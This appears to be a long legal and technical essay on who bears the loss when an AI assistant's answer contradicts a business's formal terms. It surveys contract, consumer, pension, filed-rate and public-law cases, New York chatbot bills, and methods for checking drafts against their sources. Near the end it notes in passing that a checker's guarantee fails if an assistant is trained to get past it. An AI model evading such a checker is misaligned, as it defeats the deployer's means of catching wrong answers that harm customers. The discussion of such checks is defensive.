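Better-drafted terms add a non-reliance clause, in which the customer states that she did not rely on anything outside the contract. The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's decision in *First Tower Trustees Ltd v CDS (Superstores International) Limited* (2018).

CDS, the retailer that trades as The Range, rented warehouse space in Barnsley. Before it signed the lease, the landlords' solicitors told it, in reply to its written questions, that the landlords had not been notified of any environmental problems. The landlords' agents then received warnings about asbestos. The landlords had undertaken to correct their replies if they learned of anything new, but didn't pass the warnings on. In the lease, CDS acknowledged that it had not relied on any statement by the landlords. The trial judge still awarded CDS £1.4 million, and the landlords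 appealed.

The Court of Appeal accepted that businesses can bind themselves to a version of events that both know is untrue, a doctrine called contractual estoppel. So at common law CDS couldn't deny its own acknowledgement. But under section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a term that excludes liability for misrepresentation has no effect unless it is reasonable. The landlords argued that their clause excluded nothing, because without reliance there was no liability to exclude. The court disagreed because the landlords would have been liable if the clause had not been there, so the clause had to be reasonable to take effect.

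The clause failed because it made asking questions and getting answers pointless. A companion agreement for another part of the building had a similar clause with an exception for written replies from the landlords' solicitors, and the trial judge found that one reasonable. Courts have upheld clauses with such an exception where both sides had lawyers and similar bargaining power, and where a buyer who cared about a point could get a formal answer to it.

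This reasoning fits AI assistants well. A manufacturer's trade assistant might tell a retailer that it can return unsold coats within 60 days, while the order form gives 30. If the form bars reliance on any of the assistant's answers, the manufacturer has invited questions and made the replies worthless. A form that lets the retailer rely on anything the sales team confirms by email is much easier to defend. The manufacturer could object that the court put great weight on the special role of formal enquiries in property deals, and that nobody treats a chat window that way. I think this objection would help somewhat, but not if the manufacturer advertises the assistant as the place to ask about trade terms.

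### Fraud

In English law, no clause protects a business from liability for its own fraud. Delaware law, which governs many large US company sales, sets a different limit. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *ABRY Partners V, L.P. v. F&W Acquisition LLC* (2006), one private equity firm had bought a magazine and book publisher from another for $500 million. The buyer alleged that the seller and the publisher's managers had manipulated the accounts and that the business was worth closer to $400 million. The contract capped claims for false statements at $20 million, a fifth of the alleged loss.

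The court held that the cap could apply to errors but not to lies. If the buyer could prove that the seller had lied about a fact stated in the contract, or knew that the publisher had lied about one, the buyer could undo the sale or claim its full loss. But the buyer had also promised that it was not relying on anything outside the contract, and Delaware courts hold sophisticated parties to such promises, even when the statement outside the contract was a lie.

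A chat answer is normally outside the contract. A Delaware retailer that signs a clear non-reliance clause could therefore lose its claim over "60 days" even if the manufacturer knew the answer was false. But the clause has to be explicit. In a later Delaware case, *FdG Logistics*, the contract only stated that it was the entire agreement, and the buyer could still sue for fraud, according to JD Supra.

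*ABRY* also leaves a gap for AI, because its exception covers a party that "consciously" conveys an untruth. A business that ignores repeated complaints about its assistant's answer may be reckless, but it's harder to show that anyone there consciously told the customer something false.

### Consumer contracts

The coat buyer is in a stronger position than a business. For UK consumer contracts, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 replaced the 1967 Act's reasonableness test with its own. Under the new test, a term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The 2015 Act also lists terms that may be unfair. One entry closely matches the shop's clause. It covers terms that limit the trader's duty to honour its agents' commitments, or that make the trader's own commitments depend on a formality. The list comes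 from an EU directive, so courts in EU countries use much the same one.

A term on the list isn't automatically unfair. A court would look at how the shop presented it and what else the customer knew. I expect this clause to fail, because the shop uses the assistant to help sell coats and then uses small print to take back what the assistant told the buyer. Where the Act makes a trader's statement part of a contract for services, the trader can't exclude its liability for that statement at all.

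German law gives individual agreements priority over standard terms, which would lead to a similar result if the chat answer counted as an agreement. In the Canadian case *Moffatt*, Air Canada never produced its tariff, which might have contained a clause that helped the airline.

### Answers given after the sale

An entire-agreement clause covers only statements made before the contract. Businesses often pair it with a no-oral-modification clause, under which later changes count only if both sides sign them in writing. Suppose the coat buyer first asks about returns on day 20, and the assistant tells her she has 60 days. She had planned to post the coat back on day 25, but now waits until day 45.

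*Rock Advertising* is the main English authority. Rock rented serviced offices from MWB and fell more than £12,000 behind on its payments. Its director proposed a new payment schedule to MWB's credit controller by phone. The trial judge found that she had agreed to it and had apparent authority to do so. Her boss rejected the schedule, and MWB locked Rock out. The contract required changes to be in writing and signed, so the Supreme Court held that the phone agreement had no effect.

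Courts in Canada, Australia and Germany have taken the opposite view, as had the Court of Appeal in this case. They argue that people who can make a contract informally can also drop a formality informally, and must have meant to do so when they agreed the change. The Supreme Court replied that the parties had agreed that oral changes would be invalid, not that they were forbidden. Someone who makes one anyway has probably forgotten the clause.

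The court gave several commercial reasons for enforcing these clauses. One is that formality helps a company control who can change its contracts, which applies strongly to assistants. Another is that people misremember conversations, which applies less to a chat with a transcript. A chat answer is also in writing, so the dispute would be over whether it was signed. In 2019 an English judge accepted an automatic email footer as a signature, and a customer might argue the same about an assistant's name at the end of a message.

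Estoppel is the safety valve. It can stop a business from enforcing a strict right after it has led someone to believe that it wouldn't. This suits the coat buyer, who already has a right to return the coat and only needs to stop the shop from using the 30-day deadline against her. Where a contract has a no-oral-modification clause, the Supreme Court set two minimum conditions:

- The business must have indicated, by clear words or conduct, that the change was valid despite its informality.
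- There must be something more than the informal promise itself.

"You have 60 days" probably fails both. If the shop then emails her a prepaid returns label on day 44, she has a much better case. The minimal steps Rock had taken after the phone call weren't enough.

As a consumer, she can also argue that the clause is unfair because it makes the shop's commitments depend on a formality. In US sales of goods, a clause like this on a merchant's form doesn't bind an ordinary customer unless she signs it separately.

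Even without the clause, she may have no new contract, because English law normally requires her to give something in return for the extra 30 days. The Supreme Court declined to decide how far that rule applies to changes that benefit only one side.

### "AI can make mistakes"

General warnings have become standard. In 2025 the line under ChatGPT's text box was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude's was "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." OpenAI went further in its terms, telling users not to rely on output as their only source of factual information. New York City, which deployed a chatbot for businesses, warned users that the chatbot might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content.

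English judges use an example to sort such warnings, and the Court of Appeal repeated it in *First Tower*. A car seller tells a buyer that the mileage reading is accurate, then adds that she can't rely on what he has told her. He has still made the statement and is only trying to avoid responsibility for it. If he instead says that the clock reads 20,000 miles but he has no idea whether that is true, he hasn't vouched for the mileage.

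"You have 60 days. Different periods apply to coats" is like the second seller's statement, because it limits a specific claim. "AI can make mistakes" is harder to classify. It expresses uncertainty but doesn't identify anything the shop doesn't know. If every employee wore a "Staff can make mistakes" badge, few people would think the shop was no longer responsible for what its employees told customers.

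The shop's software gives 10,000 answers about returns a month, and 100 of them are wrong. If every answer carries the same warning, a customer who sees it still faces a 1% chance of error. If the software instead puts a warning on only 500 answers, including 80 of the wrong ones, a customer who sees it faces a 16% chance of error.

| Answer | Chance that it is wrong | Average saving from checking |
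|---|---|---|
| Any answer, same warning on all | 1% | 24p |
| One of the 500 with a specific warning | 16% | £3.84 |
| One of the 9,500 without a warning | 0.2% | 5p |

The savings rest on the same assumptions as the earlier example, in which checking took 40p worth of the customer's time. She should therefore check only when she sees the specific warning. The general warning gives her no reason to treat one answer differently from another.

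The facts of *First Tower* also suggest that telling people to check isn't enough. The landlords' replies repeatedly ended with the words "the Buyer must satisfy itself", but the trial judge still found a misrepresentation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, general warnings helped the company, but ChatGPT had also told the user it couldn't open the document in question.

A warning can matter more when the user has no contract with the speaker. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank gave a credit reference "without responsibility", and the House of Lords held that those words protected it. Parliament later made many such disclaimers enforceable only if reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), surveyors valued a modest house for a lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, who relied on their report. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable after considering, among other things,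 how difficult the surveyors' task was and whether the buyer could practicably have got advice elsewhere.

In the coat example, those two factors favour different sides. The customer could have checked the returns page for free, which favours the shop. But stating its own returns period is a very easy task for a shop, which favours the customer. The developer of a general-purpose assistant has a better case on the difficulty of the task. For UK consumers, the fairness test in the 2015 Act now covers notices as well as contract terms, so a shop can't avoid it by putting its disclaimer under the chat window.

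### New York's bill on chatbot answers

The bill mentioned earlier that would make New York businesses liable for misleading chatbot information deals directly with disclaimers. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 5668* (2025) applies to a "proprietor", which means anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot, including a government body. Developers that only license their technology to a proprietor are exempt. For chatbots that stand in for human representatives or otherwise act for the proprietor, the main provisions on financial loss are:

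- The proprietor may not disclaim liability for "materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information" that causes a user financial loss or other demonstrable harm.
- It escapes liability if it corrects the information and substantially cures the harm within 30 days of notice.
- It must ensure that the chatbot's information is accurate and matches its formal policies, product details and terms of service.
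- Merely telling users that they are talking to a chatbot is not a valid disclaimer, although the bill requires that notice too.

The bill covers cases like the coat answer. It treats the shop's formal policy as the standard of accuracy, but makes the shop responsible when the assistant gives an answer that differs from it. If the buyer complains on day 45, the shop has until day 75 to correct the answer and refund her.

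The bill forbids proprietors to disclaim liability for financial loss, but it doesn't clearly create that liability, because it gives users no express right to sue. A court might still require the customer to prove misrepresentation or breach of contract. The shop could then argue that "AI can make mistakes" is only evidence that she shouldn't have relied on the answer, not a disclaimer. An English court would look at the warning's substance over its form, as in *First Tower*, but the bill would be clearer if it dealt with such warnings expressly.

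The bill appears to have ended the 2026 session in committee. PRIA's bill tracker page, *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*, shows that it reached third reading in the Senate in March 2025, went to the Rules Committee that June, and returned to the Internet and Technology Committee on 7 January 2026, with no later action. The matching Assembly bill, A222A, was also in committee in January. Unless both chambers pass it by the end of the year, somebody will have to reintroduce it.

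It is easy to confuse with S7263, which covers chatbots that give advice reserved for licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Both bills would add a section numbered 390-f to the same New York statute. S7263 does give users an express right to sue, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*, and its sponsor introduced a new version in August. The restrictions New York enacted in October concern companion chatbots and children, according to the Associated Press's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and wouldn't help a misinformed shopper.

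The best argument for S5668 is that customers could stop worrying about the wording of disclaimers. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant interviewed about a different bill in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026), made the general point that a customer who gets bad advice cares who is responsible, not whether the advice came from a person or a model. The New Jersey bill goes further, since it could make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers took all reasonable care.

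Perkins Coie warns that S7263 may lead businesses to restrict or abandon useful chatbots for fear of lawsuits. That worry applies only partly to S5668, because a shop can check its assistant against its own returns policy far more easily than it can decide where legal information becomes legal advice. The worry is more serious for a general-purpose assistant, whose operator might also count as a proprietor and could face claims about incorrect information on any subject.

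Small businesses have a fairer complaint. The original Assembly text, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), covered only organisations with more than 20 employees, but the amended version dropped that limit. A small shop would be liable for faults in software it can't inspect, while the developer that licensed it the software is exempt. The shop could still seek to recover its loss from the developer, but the bill does nothing about the developer's cap on liability.

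The 30-day cure lightens this burden. If ten customers lose £240 each in a month and three complain, the shop can refund those three for £720 and avoid a lawsuit, while the other seven get nothing. But the shop also has to correct the information to qualify, so the first complaint would give it a strong reason to fix the answer for everyone who asks afterwards.

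## Where the law lets the source prevail over a wrong summary

A shop that wants its small print to overrule its assistant must pass fairness tests. But in some areas, such as pensions, freight rates and disability benefits, the law itself puts the official text above a mistaken account of it, even if someone reasonably relied on the mistake. These areas are the best argument for letting the cited source prevail, because a shop could fairly ask why its returns page should be treated differently.

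### Pension plans

ERISA, the 1974 federal statute on employee benefits, requires US employers to give members of a pension plan a readable summary of it. Few members read the plan itself, so they depend on the summary much as the coat buyer depends on the assistant's answer.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011) concerned about 25,000 members of an insurer's plan. In 1998 CIGNA replaced a pension based on salary and length of service with individual accounts. It told employees that its opening deposit in each account represented the full value of what they had already earned, which was untrue. Janice Amara had earned $1,833 a month from age 55, but her deposit would have bought her only $900 a month at that age. CIGNA also told staff that it wouldn't save money from the change, when the new plan saved it $10 million a year. (It later said it had spent the savings on other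 benefits.)

The court rejected the US government's argument that the summaries were part of the plan and that employees could therefore enforce them directly. ERISA requires summaries to inform members of their rights "under the plan", which suggests that a summary is not the plan. The statute also has the sponsor set the plan's terms and the administrator explain them. An administrator shouldn't be able to change the terms by misdescribing them, even when one company does both jobs, as CIGNA did. The court also feared that if summaries were binding, administrators would write them in "the language of lawyers" and employees would stop understanding them.

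The employees could still seek remedies that courts of equity developed for trusts and contracts:

- **Reformation:** the court rewrites the document, typically because one side's fraud left the other mistaken about its terms.
- **Estoppel:** the court holds someone to a statement that another person relied on.
- **Surcharge:** a person entrusted with the plan pays for the harm caused by a breach of duty.

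Surcharge requires proof of actual harm but not of reliance. An employee who never read the summary may still have been harmed, because colleagues who read an accurate one might have warned her.

When the case went back, the trial judge chose reformation, and an appeal court upheld this in Justia's *Amara v. CIGNA Corp* (2014). Suppose an employee had earned a pension of $11,667 a year under the old plan. At retirement, her opening deposit under the new plan bought $8,000 a year and CIGNA's later deposits bought $6,000, for a total of $14,000. The plan as written gave her the larger of $11,667 and $14,000, so her later years of work added only $2,333. The reformed plan gave her $11,667 plus $6,000, or $17,667. The plan had legally prevailed over the summary, but the employees got roughly the pension they had been led to expect.

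That result depended on CIGNA having misled them on purpose. If a personnel department's assistant gets the retirement age wrong by accident, reformation is harder to justify, and an employee who can't prove reliance would probably need surcharge. Antonin Scalia, who agreed only that summaries aren't plan terms, thought the court should have said nothing about these remedies, and some lower courts have declined to follow what the court said about them. Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Seeks Government View in Ruby Tuesday Benefits Suit* (2026) reports that five federal appeals courts have allowed surcharge to some degree and two have refused it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supports surcharge, but only against a fiduciary, meaning someone who owes the plan's members a duty of loyalty and care. An assistant's developer would argue that it isn't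 a fiduciary, just as the actuaries who escaped a damages claim in an earlier case weren't.

### Prospectus summaries

A company that offers shares or bonds to the public in the EU usually has to publish a prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages and opens with a short summary. Under article 11 of the Prospectus Regulation (2017/1129), nobody is liable solely on the basis of the summary unless, when read together with the rest of the prospectus, it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent, or lacks key information that investors need.

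Article 11 protects a company when its summary is merely short, but the exceptions cover summaries that contradict their source, which are the cases that matter most here. If a bond's summary gives the repayment date as 2030 and leaves out a minor procedural condition on page 180, the company is probably not liable, because the full text supplies the condition. If the summary gives the interest rate as 6% and the terms provide for 5%, the company can be liable because the two are inconsistent.

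An investor who relied on the 6% gets compensation under national law, but the bond keeps paying everybody 5%. In Germany, an investor who bought soon after the securities first went on the market can generally hand them back for what she paid, up to the issue price. Keeping the rate at 5% makes sense because bonds change hands. A later buyer can't know which text the first owner read, and nobody could price a bond whose interest rate depended on that.

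Under the same approach, the shop would owe the coat buyer compensation because "60 days" contradicts the returns page, even though the page would remain correct for everyone else.

### Regulated prices

American railways once gave secret discounts to favoured customers. Congress responded by making carriers file their rates with a regulator and charge everyone the filed rate. Courts enforced this so strictly that a customer quoted a lower price still owed the filed one. In *Louisville & Nashville v. Maxwell* (1915), the customer was a passenger who had paid too little for round-trip train tickets from Nashville to Salt Lake City. The court held: "Ignorance or misquotation of rates is not an excuse". The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) was still quoting the passage decades later.

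The U.S. Supreme Court's *Maislin Industries, U.S., Inc. v. Primary Steel, Inc.* (1990) shows how far this filed-rate doctrine goes. Between 1981 and 1983, a trucking company, Quinn Freight Lines, agreed to charge a steel company less than its filed rates and never filed the lower ones. After Quinn's parent company went bankrupt, the estate billed the steel company for the difference, about $188,000. The regulator thought it unfair to collect the money, because the steel company had relied on Quinn to file the rates, reasonably believed the quoted prices were correct, and paid them in full. The court held that the regulator had no power to excuse the steel company from paying. For the coat buyer, the equivalent would be paying £200 and being billed another £40 two years later because the shop's listed price was £240.

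The doctrine covers services as well as prices. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Central Office Telephone, Inc.*, a company that resold AT&T's long-distance service complained that AT&T had promised it more than the filed tariff offered. A jury awarded damages, but the court held that federal law barred the claims. Even a deliberate lie about the rate doesn't bind the carrier, according to a passage from the judgment quoted in a later decision on FindLaw. Rehnquist (1998) agreed with the result and tied the doctrine to its purpose of treating all customers equally. He thought it mattered that the reseller's tort claim was really its contract claim under another name. That reasoning leaves room for claims that don't ask for better terms than the tariff's.

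A misled customer therefore gets very little, although she can argue that the filed rate was unreasonable. Congress eventually decided the results were too harsh for trucking. In 1993 it let many customers settle bills like the steel company's for a fraction of the amount billed, and a year later it ended most filing of individual truckers' rates.

Under a related rule in section 67 of the Canada Transportation Act, an airline must publish a tariff for its domestic flights and may not apply a fare or condition that the tariff doesn't contain. If Air Canada had produced its tariff in *Moffatt*, it could have argued that the law forbade the refund its chatbot described.

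The passenger's best reply would be that damages for a careless statement aren't a fare, so an airline can pay them without breaking section 67. An American court applying the filed-rate doctrine would probably reject that reply, since the damages would work as a private discount. A Canadian court has less reason to reject it, because Canadian airlines write their own domestic tariffs and can change them without a regulator's approval. The Act also lets the regulator strike out unreasonable terms and order an airline that fails to follow its tariff to compensate passengers for their expenses. These powers mostly protect passengers, so it would be odd to read the Act as protecting an airline that misinformed one.

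### Wrong advice from public bodies

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a federal disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. His pension would stop if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn.

Before 1982, pensioners lost their payments only if they went over the limit two years in a row. Congress then reduced this to one year. The specialist told Richmond the old rule and gave him an official form, correct in 1981, that also stated it. Richmond earned $19,936, went over the limit, and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. An AI assistant makes the same error when it relies on an outdated copy of a page. Richmond was worse off than the coat buyer in one respect, because the source he received was also wrong and checking it would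 only have reassured him.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Richmond by seven votes to two in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as a statute authorises, and the statute excluded him. The majority worried that officials who disliked a new limit on benefits could defeat it by telling people that it didn't apply. It also predicted endless claims of misinformation, some of them invented. It expected agencies to respond by giving less advice, which would most hurt people who couldn't afford lawyers.

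John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "a red herring", because Congress had already set aside money for these pensions and the dispute was only about the rules for paying it out. Thurgood Marshall dissented. He thought the government should bear the cost of its own mistake, since Richmond had asked the right question and relied on the answer. He pointed out that courts had allowed for the possibility of such claims for almost 30 years with no noticeable drain on public money.

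Richmond kept the pay for the overtime he had worked. He earned $7,442 more in 1986 than his average for the previous four years, so even after losing the pension payments he was $3,449 ahead before tax. He could also ask Congress for a law in his favour. Congress had passed one a few years earlier for someone who missed a deadline under the same section of the pension statute because a personnel officer had misinformed them.

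Congress sometimes provides relief for a whole group instead. Under a 1989 law, a person who fails to apply for certain Social Security benefits because of misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency can be treated as having applied on the date they received the misinformation. An AI assistant is neither an officer nor an employee, so it is unclear whether the law would help someone misinformed by the agency's assistant. Agencies can also sometimes pay for their own mistakes. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, applied *Richmond* to a federal employee who owed interest on a pension deposit. The interest couldn't be waived, but guidance quoted in the decision lets an agency pay interest caused by its errors if it has authority to spend money that way.

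UK law gives somewhat more weight to official statements. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, courts can hold a public body to a clear promise that it had the power to make. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a care home where it had promised a severely disabled resident a home for life. But the doctrine can't authorise a payment that a statute forbids. For statements by the tax authority, *MFK Underwriting* (1990) requires words that are "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". If an official assistant's answer linked to a page containing an exception, the authority would surely argue that the link was a qualification.

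### Official advice from software

The US tax agency, the IRS, has an online tool called the Interactive Tax Assistant. A user picks a topic, answers a series of questions, and gets a conclusion about her taxes. The tool follows a decision tree that people wrote in advance and is not a language model.

In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the American tax-law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky argue that the tool's answers sometimes depart from the law because the agency presents complicated or disputed rules as if they were simple. They call this "simplexity". The departures can favor the taxpayer or hurt her. A taxpayer who wrongly hears that she can't deduct an expense pays too much and probably never finds out.

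Suppose the tool wrongly tells a woman who pays tax at 22% that she can deduct a $4,000 expense. She underpays by $880. If the IRS notices, she owes the $880 plus interest and may face a 20% penalty of $176. Her reliance on the tool could help her argue against the penalty, but not against the tax. A federal statute does cancel penalties caused by wrong written advice from an IRS officer or employee, but only if the taxpayer made a specific written request for the advice, and according to the tool's disclaimer, its answers don't qualify.

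Blank and Osofsky object that this divides taxpayers by wealth. Someone with a valuable transaction can pay for a private ruling that generally binds the IRS, or for a lawyer's opinion that may protect her from penalties. People who can't afford either use the free tool and carry the risk that it is wrong. This weakens the argument in *Richmond* that poorer people gain most when the government isn't liable for its advice, because even though they may well gain from having more advice, they also bear most of the harm from its errors.

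New York City's chatbot for businesses misstated the law more obviously. The city launched it in 2023, and the news sites The Markup and The City tested it the next year. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*, it told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers.

These answers show why official advice sometimes must not be binding. If the answer from the city's chatbot bound the city and everyone else, a tenant turned away by a landlord could unknowingly lose her legal protection, even though she had never used the chatbot. The landlord might use the answer to argue for a smaller fine, but it shouldn't affect what he owes the tenant. The same goes for a waiter whose employer kept his tips.

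Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small businesses, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel about the city's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). He then talked about trust, so he presumably meant that the city mustn't let it happen. The remark is also mostly right as a prediction about liability in the US, where public bodies can often escape claims that a business would lose.

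The chatbot was still online in January 2026, when the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would end it. He complained that it cost about half a million dollars. He had also called it "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, and that the city had not yet set a date for taking it down. VICE describes it as discontinued.

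### Do these reasons apply to a returns page?

Equal treatment is the main reason for the filed-rate doctrine, and it hardly applies to the coat. No law requires a shop to give every customer the same returns period, and shops often make exceptions. A few shops do sell at regulated prices. German booksellers, for example, must charge the publisher's fixed price for most new books. If a bookshop's assistant offers a €20 novel for €15, the shop can't lawfully sell it at that price. This is because a statute fixes the price, not because the assistant cited a page with the correct figure.

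The argument about public money doesn't apply either. A wrong refund comes out of the shop's own funds, and no legislature has set conditions on how the shop may spend them. The chat transcript also guards against invented claims about what the customer was told. Richmond, unusually, had a written form to prove what he was told.

Protecting third parties is a stronger argument in some sales than in this one. Nobody else relies on the returns page to know what happens to this coat, and no tenant loses a home if the shop takes it back. But suppose she bought it from a small seller on an online marketplace, and the marketplace's assistant promised her 60 days when the seller had published 30. The seller may have had no control over the assistant, so it would be unfair to make the seller take the coat back. The marketplace could still fairly be made to pay her £240.

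*Amara*'s point about who may set the terms looks more promising for the shop, since the assistant has no authority to write its returns policy. But the court was dividing power between two legal roles that a statute had created. No statute separates those roles for the shop, which fills both and can change either text whenever it likes.

The worry about long, legalistic summaries also applies to AI assistants. If every omission bound the shop, its assistant might recite the whole returns policy in answer to a simple question. The EU's rule for prospectuses deals with this fairly well, because it lets a summary leave out details that the full document supplies, but not contradict that document. "You have 30 days to return it" is no longer than "You have 60 days to return it", so the shop can't blame the error on the need to be brief.

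Where the formal text prevails, the law also provides some safeguards. A regulator could review filed rates, and another approves a prospectus before investors see it. ERISA requires accurate summaries and gives courts some power to compensate people misled by inaccurate ones. These safeguards aren't always enough, as the steel company's case shows, but a shop's returns page usually has none of them. The shop writes the page alone, invites customers to ask the assistant instead of reading it, and then relies on the page when honoring the assistant's answer would be expensive.

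Marshall objected to this unfairness, and it is hard to justify by the cost of correcting it. Suppose a benefits agency's assistant gives 10,000 answers a year, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong answer costs someone $4,000. Under *Richmond*, 100 people lose $4,000 each. Compensating them would cost the agency $400,000, or $40 an answer, which might make it close the service. The coat shop's losses of £2,400 a month come to 24p an answer. It can add that to its prices and keep answering questions, and it has good reason to, because the answers help it sell coats.

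## What the assistant and its deployer should do about a conflict

How an assistant should handle a conflict depends on whether anyone has relied on its answer. While "60 days" is only a draft, the assistant should correct it to match the returns page before the coat buyer sees it. Once she has bought the coat because of the answer, the page can't undo her reliance on it, and the shop has to work out what it owes her.

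### Checking a draft

Take the returns page from earlier, which gives 60 days for unworn items and, two sentences later, 30 days for coats. A careful assistant would handle it in four steps:

1. Fetch the current version of the text that sets the rule, and read the whole page, including parts that the search didn't return.
2. Copy out the operative words, meaning the ones that decide this customer's question, with any exception. Here they are "Coats and jackets, however, must reach us within 30 days of delivery."
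3. Split the draft into single claims and compare each one with the quotation.
4. Send the draft, rewrite it, decline to answer, or pass the question to a person.

| Result of the comparison | Action |
|---|---|
| The page supports the claim and nothing on it contradicts the claim | Send |
| The page clearly contradicts the claim | Rewrite from the quotation |
| The page doesn't cover the point | Decline, and tell the customer that the page doesn't cover it |
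| Two texts conflict, or the page won't load | Pass to a person |

A rewritten draft goes back to step 3, since the model can make a new mistake while fixing the old one.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems in which the model directs its own searches, describes a similar routine and its drawbacks. Checking roughly doubles the user's wait because the system has to finish a draft first. Checking also can't correct a claim if the documents don't contain the right answer. A system that must cite something for every claim may attach an irrelevant passage to satisfy the format, so the assistant needs permission to decline.

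### What quoting achieves

Asking a model to work from quotations instead of full passages can make both its answers and its citations worse. In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of producing cited answers on five small open models and four sets of general questions. One method replaced the retrieved passages with verbatim extracts. Compared with giving the model the full passages, this lowered the average score for correct answers by 0.8 to 6.3 points out of 100 and the score for citation quality by 2.9 to 9.5 points, with both scores falling on all five models.

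The extracts probably left out words the model needed, as a badly cut passage leaves out the coat exception. So the assistant should quote the operative words and also keep the full page in its context.

Finding the right passage in a document is harder than finding the right document. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compared methods that tie each claim to an exact passage. On a set of questions called ExpertQA, the best method scored 94 out of 100 for citing the right document, but no method scored above about 34 for locating the right passage in it. A three-sentence returns page is much easier to search than those documents, though a retailer's full terms may not be.

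Training can improve citation quality. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small model trained on examples with sentence-level citations scored 72.0 for citation quality, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024. The timing of the citation seems to matter less. In another study they cite, human judges found errors in 41% of citations that models wrote along with the text and 37% of those added afterwards.

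Software can easily check whether a quotation is genuine. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) accepts a quotation if it appears word for word in the source or scores at least 0.9 on a measure of similar meaning. For deadlines and prices, only the word-for-word test is safe, because a sentence with "60 days" in place of "30 days" might well score above 0.9. A genuine quotation can still mislead if it is the wrong one for the question, as the first sentence of the returns page is for a coat.

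### Automatic checkers

Many checkers are small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. Qian and colleagues' full method uses one to delete unsupported statements from a first draft and from notes on each passage, then has the main model combine what remains. On their main test with a Llama model, removing the checker lowered the citation score from 77.7 to 68.9 but left the correctness score almost unchanged (from 41.63 to 41.59).

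The checker may make answers more accurate even though the correctness score doesn't show it. The score counts how many of the expected facts appear in an answer, and doesn't penalise false statements alongside them. Deleting a wrong returns period wouldn't raise the score, although it matters a great deal to the customer. On questions that called for an explanation, however, the method's answers contained fewer of the expected points than those of the strongest rival methods, on all five models.

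A separate checker worked better than self-checking. On 200 questions, the citation score was 80.1 with the small checker and 73.0 when the Llama model checked its own work. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger and more expensive model, reached 79.2. The newer systems mentioned earlier caught 21 of their 26 wrong claims about research papers, so they may be better at checking themselves than a small Llama model.

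These checkers are poor at detecting claims that a model made from memory rather than from the passage it cites. In the number-swapping tests by Abbas and colleagues, a support checker gave higher average scores to one Qwen model's claims from memory (0.329) than to its claims from the passages (0.214). A plain text search for the number in the cited passage would have caught all 35 claims from memory and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the cited claims that did come from the passages.

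A text search is a good first test for numbers, but the coat answer would pass it, because "60 days" is on the page. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems for finance, gives a similar example in which an output states that an account exceeded a limit. Finding the same account and figures in the evidence doesn't establish that the balance was above the limit rather than below it.

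A better checker would look for passages that contradict the claim as well as passages that support it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes this, and lets the checker classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, or not settling it. For the coat answer, searching in both directions would find the sentence about coats as well as the general 60-day rule, where a search for support alone would stop.

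Deployers shouldn't trust a checker's advertised accuracy. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that checkers disagree so much that no single reported number is trustworthy. It recommends calibrating a checker on examples that people have judged. The usual recipe, applied to a shop, goes like this:

1. Employees collect 199 answers that contradict the policy.
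2. The checker gives each one a suspicion score.
3. The shop finds the tenth-lowest score and from then on stops every answer that scores at least that high.

If new mistakes resemble the old ones, a new wrong answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 200 possible places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of getting through. This limit holds even with a poor checker, but a poor checker will also stop many good answers. The limit can fail after the shop changes its policy, or if the developer trains the assistant to get past the checker.

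### When to stop an answer

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, and 5% of them contradict their source. A checker catches 80% of the contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers.

| | Contradicts the source | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Sent | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The share of sent answers that are wrong falls from 5% to about 1.1% (100 out of 9,125), but more than half of the stopped answers are correct. *Evidotes* (2026), a tool that adds medical evidence to people's posts about their health, had a similar problem. Its automatic check flagged 20 quotations as not supporting the claims beside them, but a doctor found that 11 of those claims did follow from their sources.

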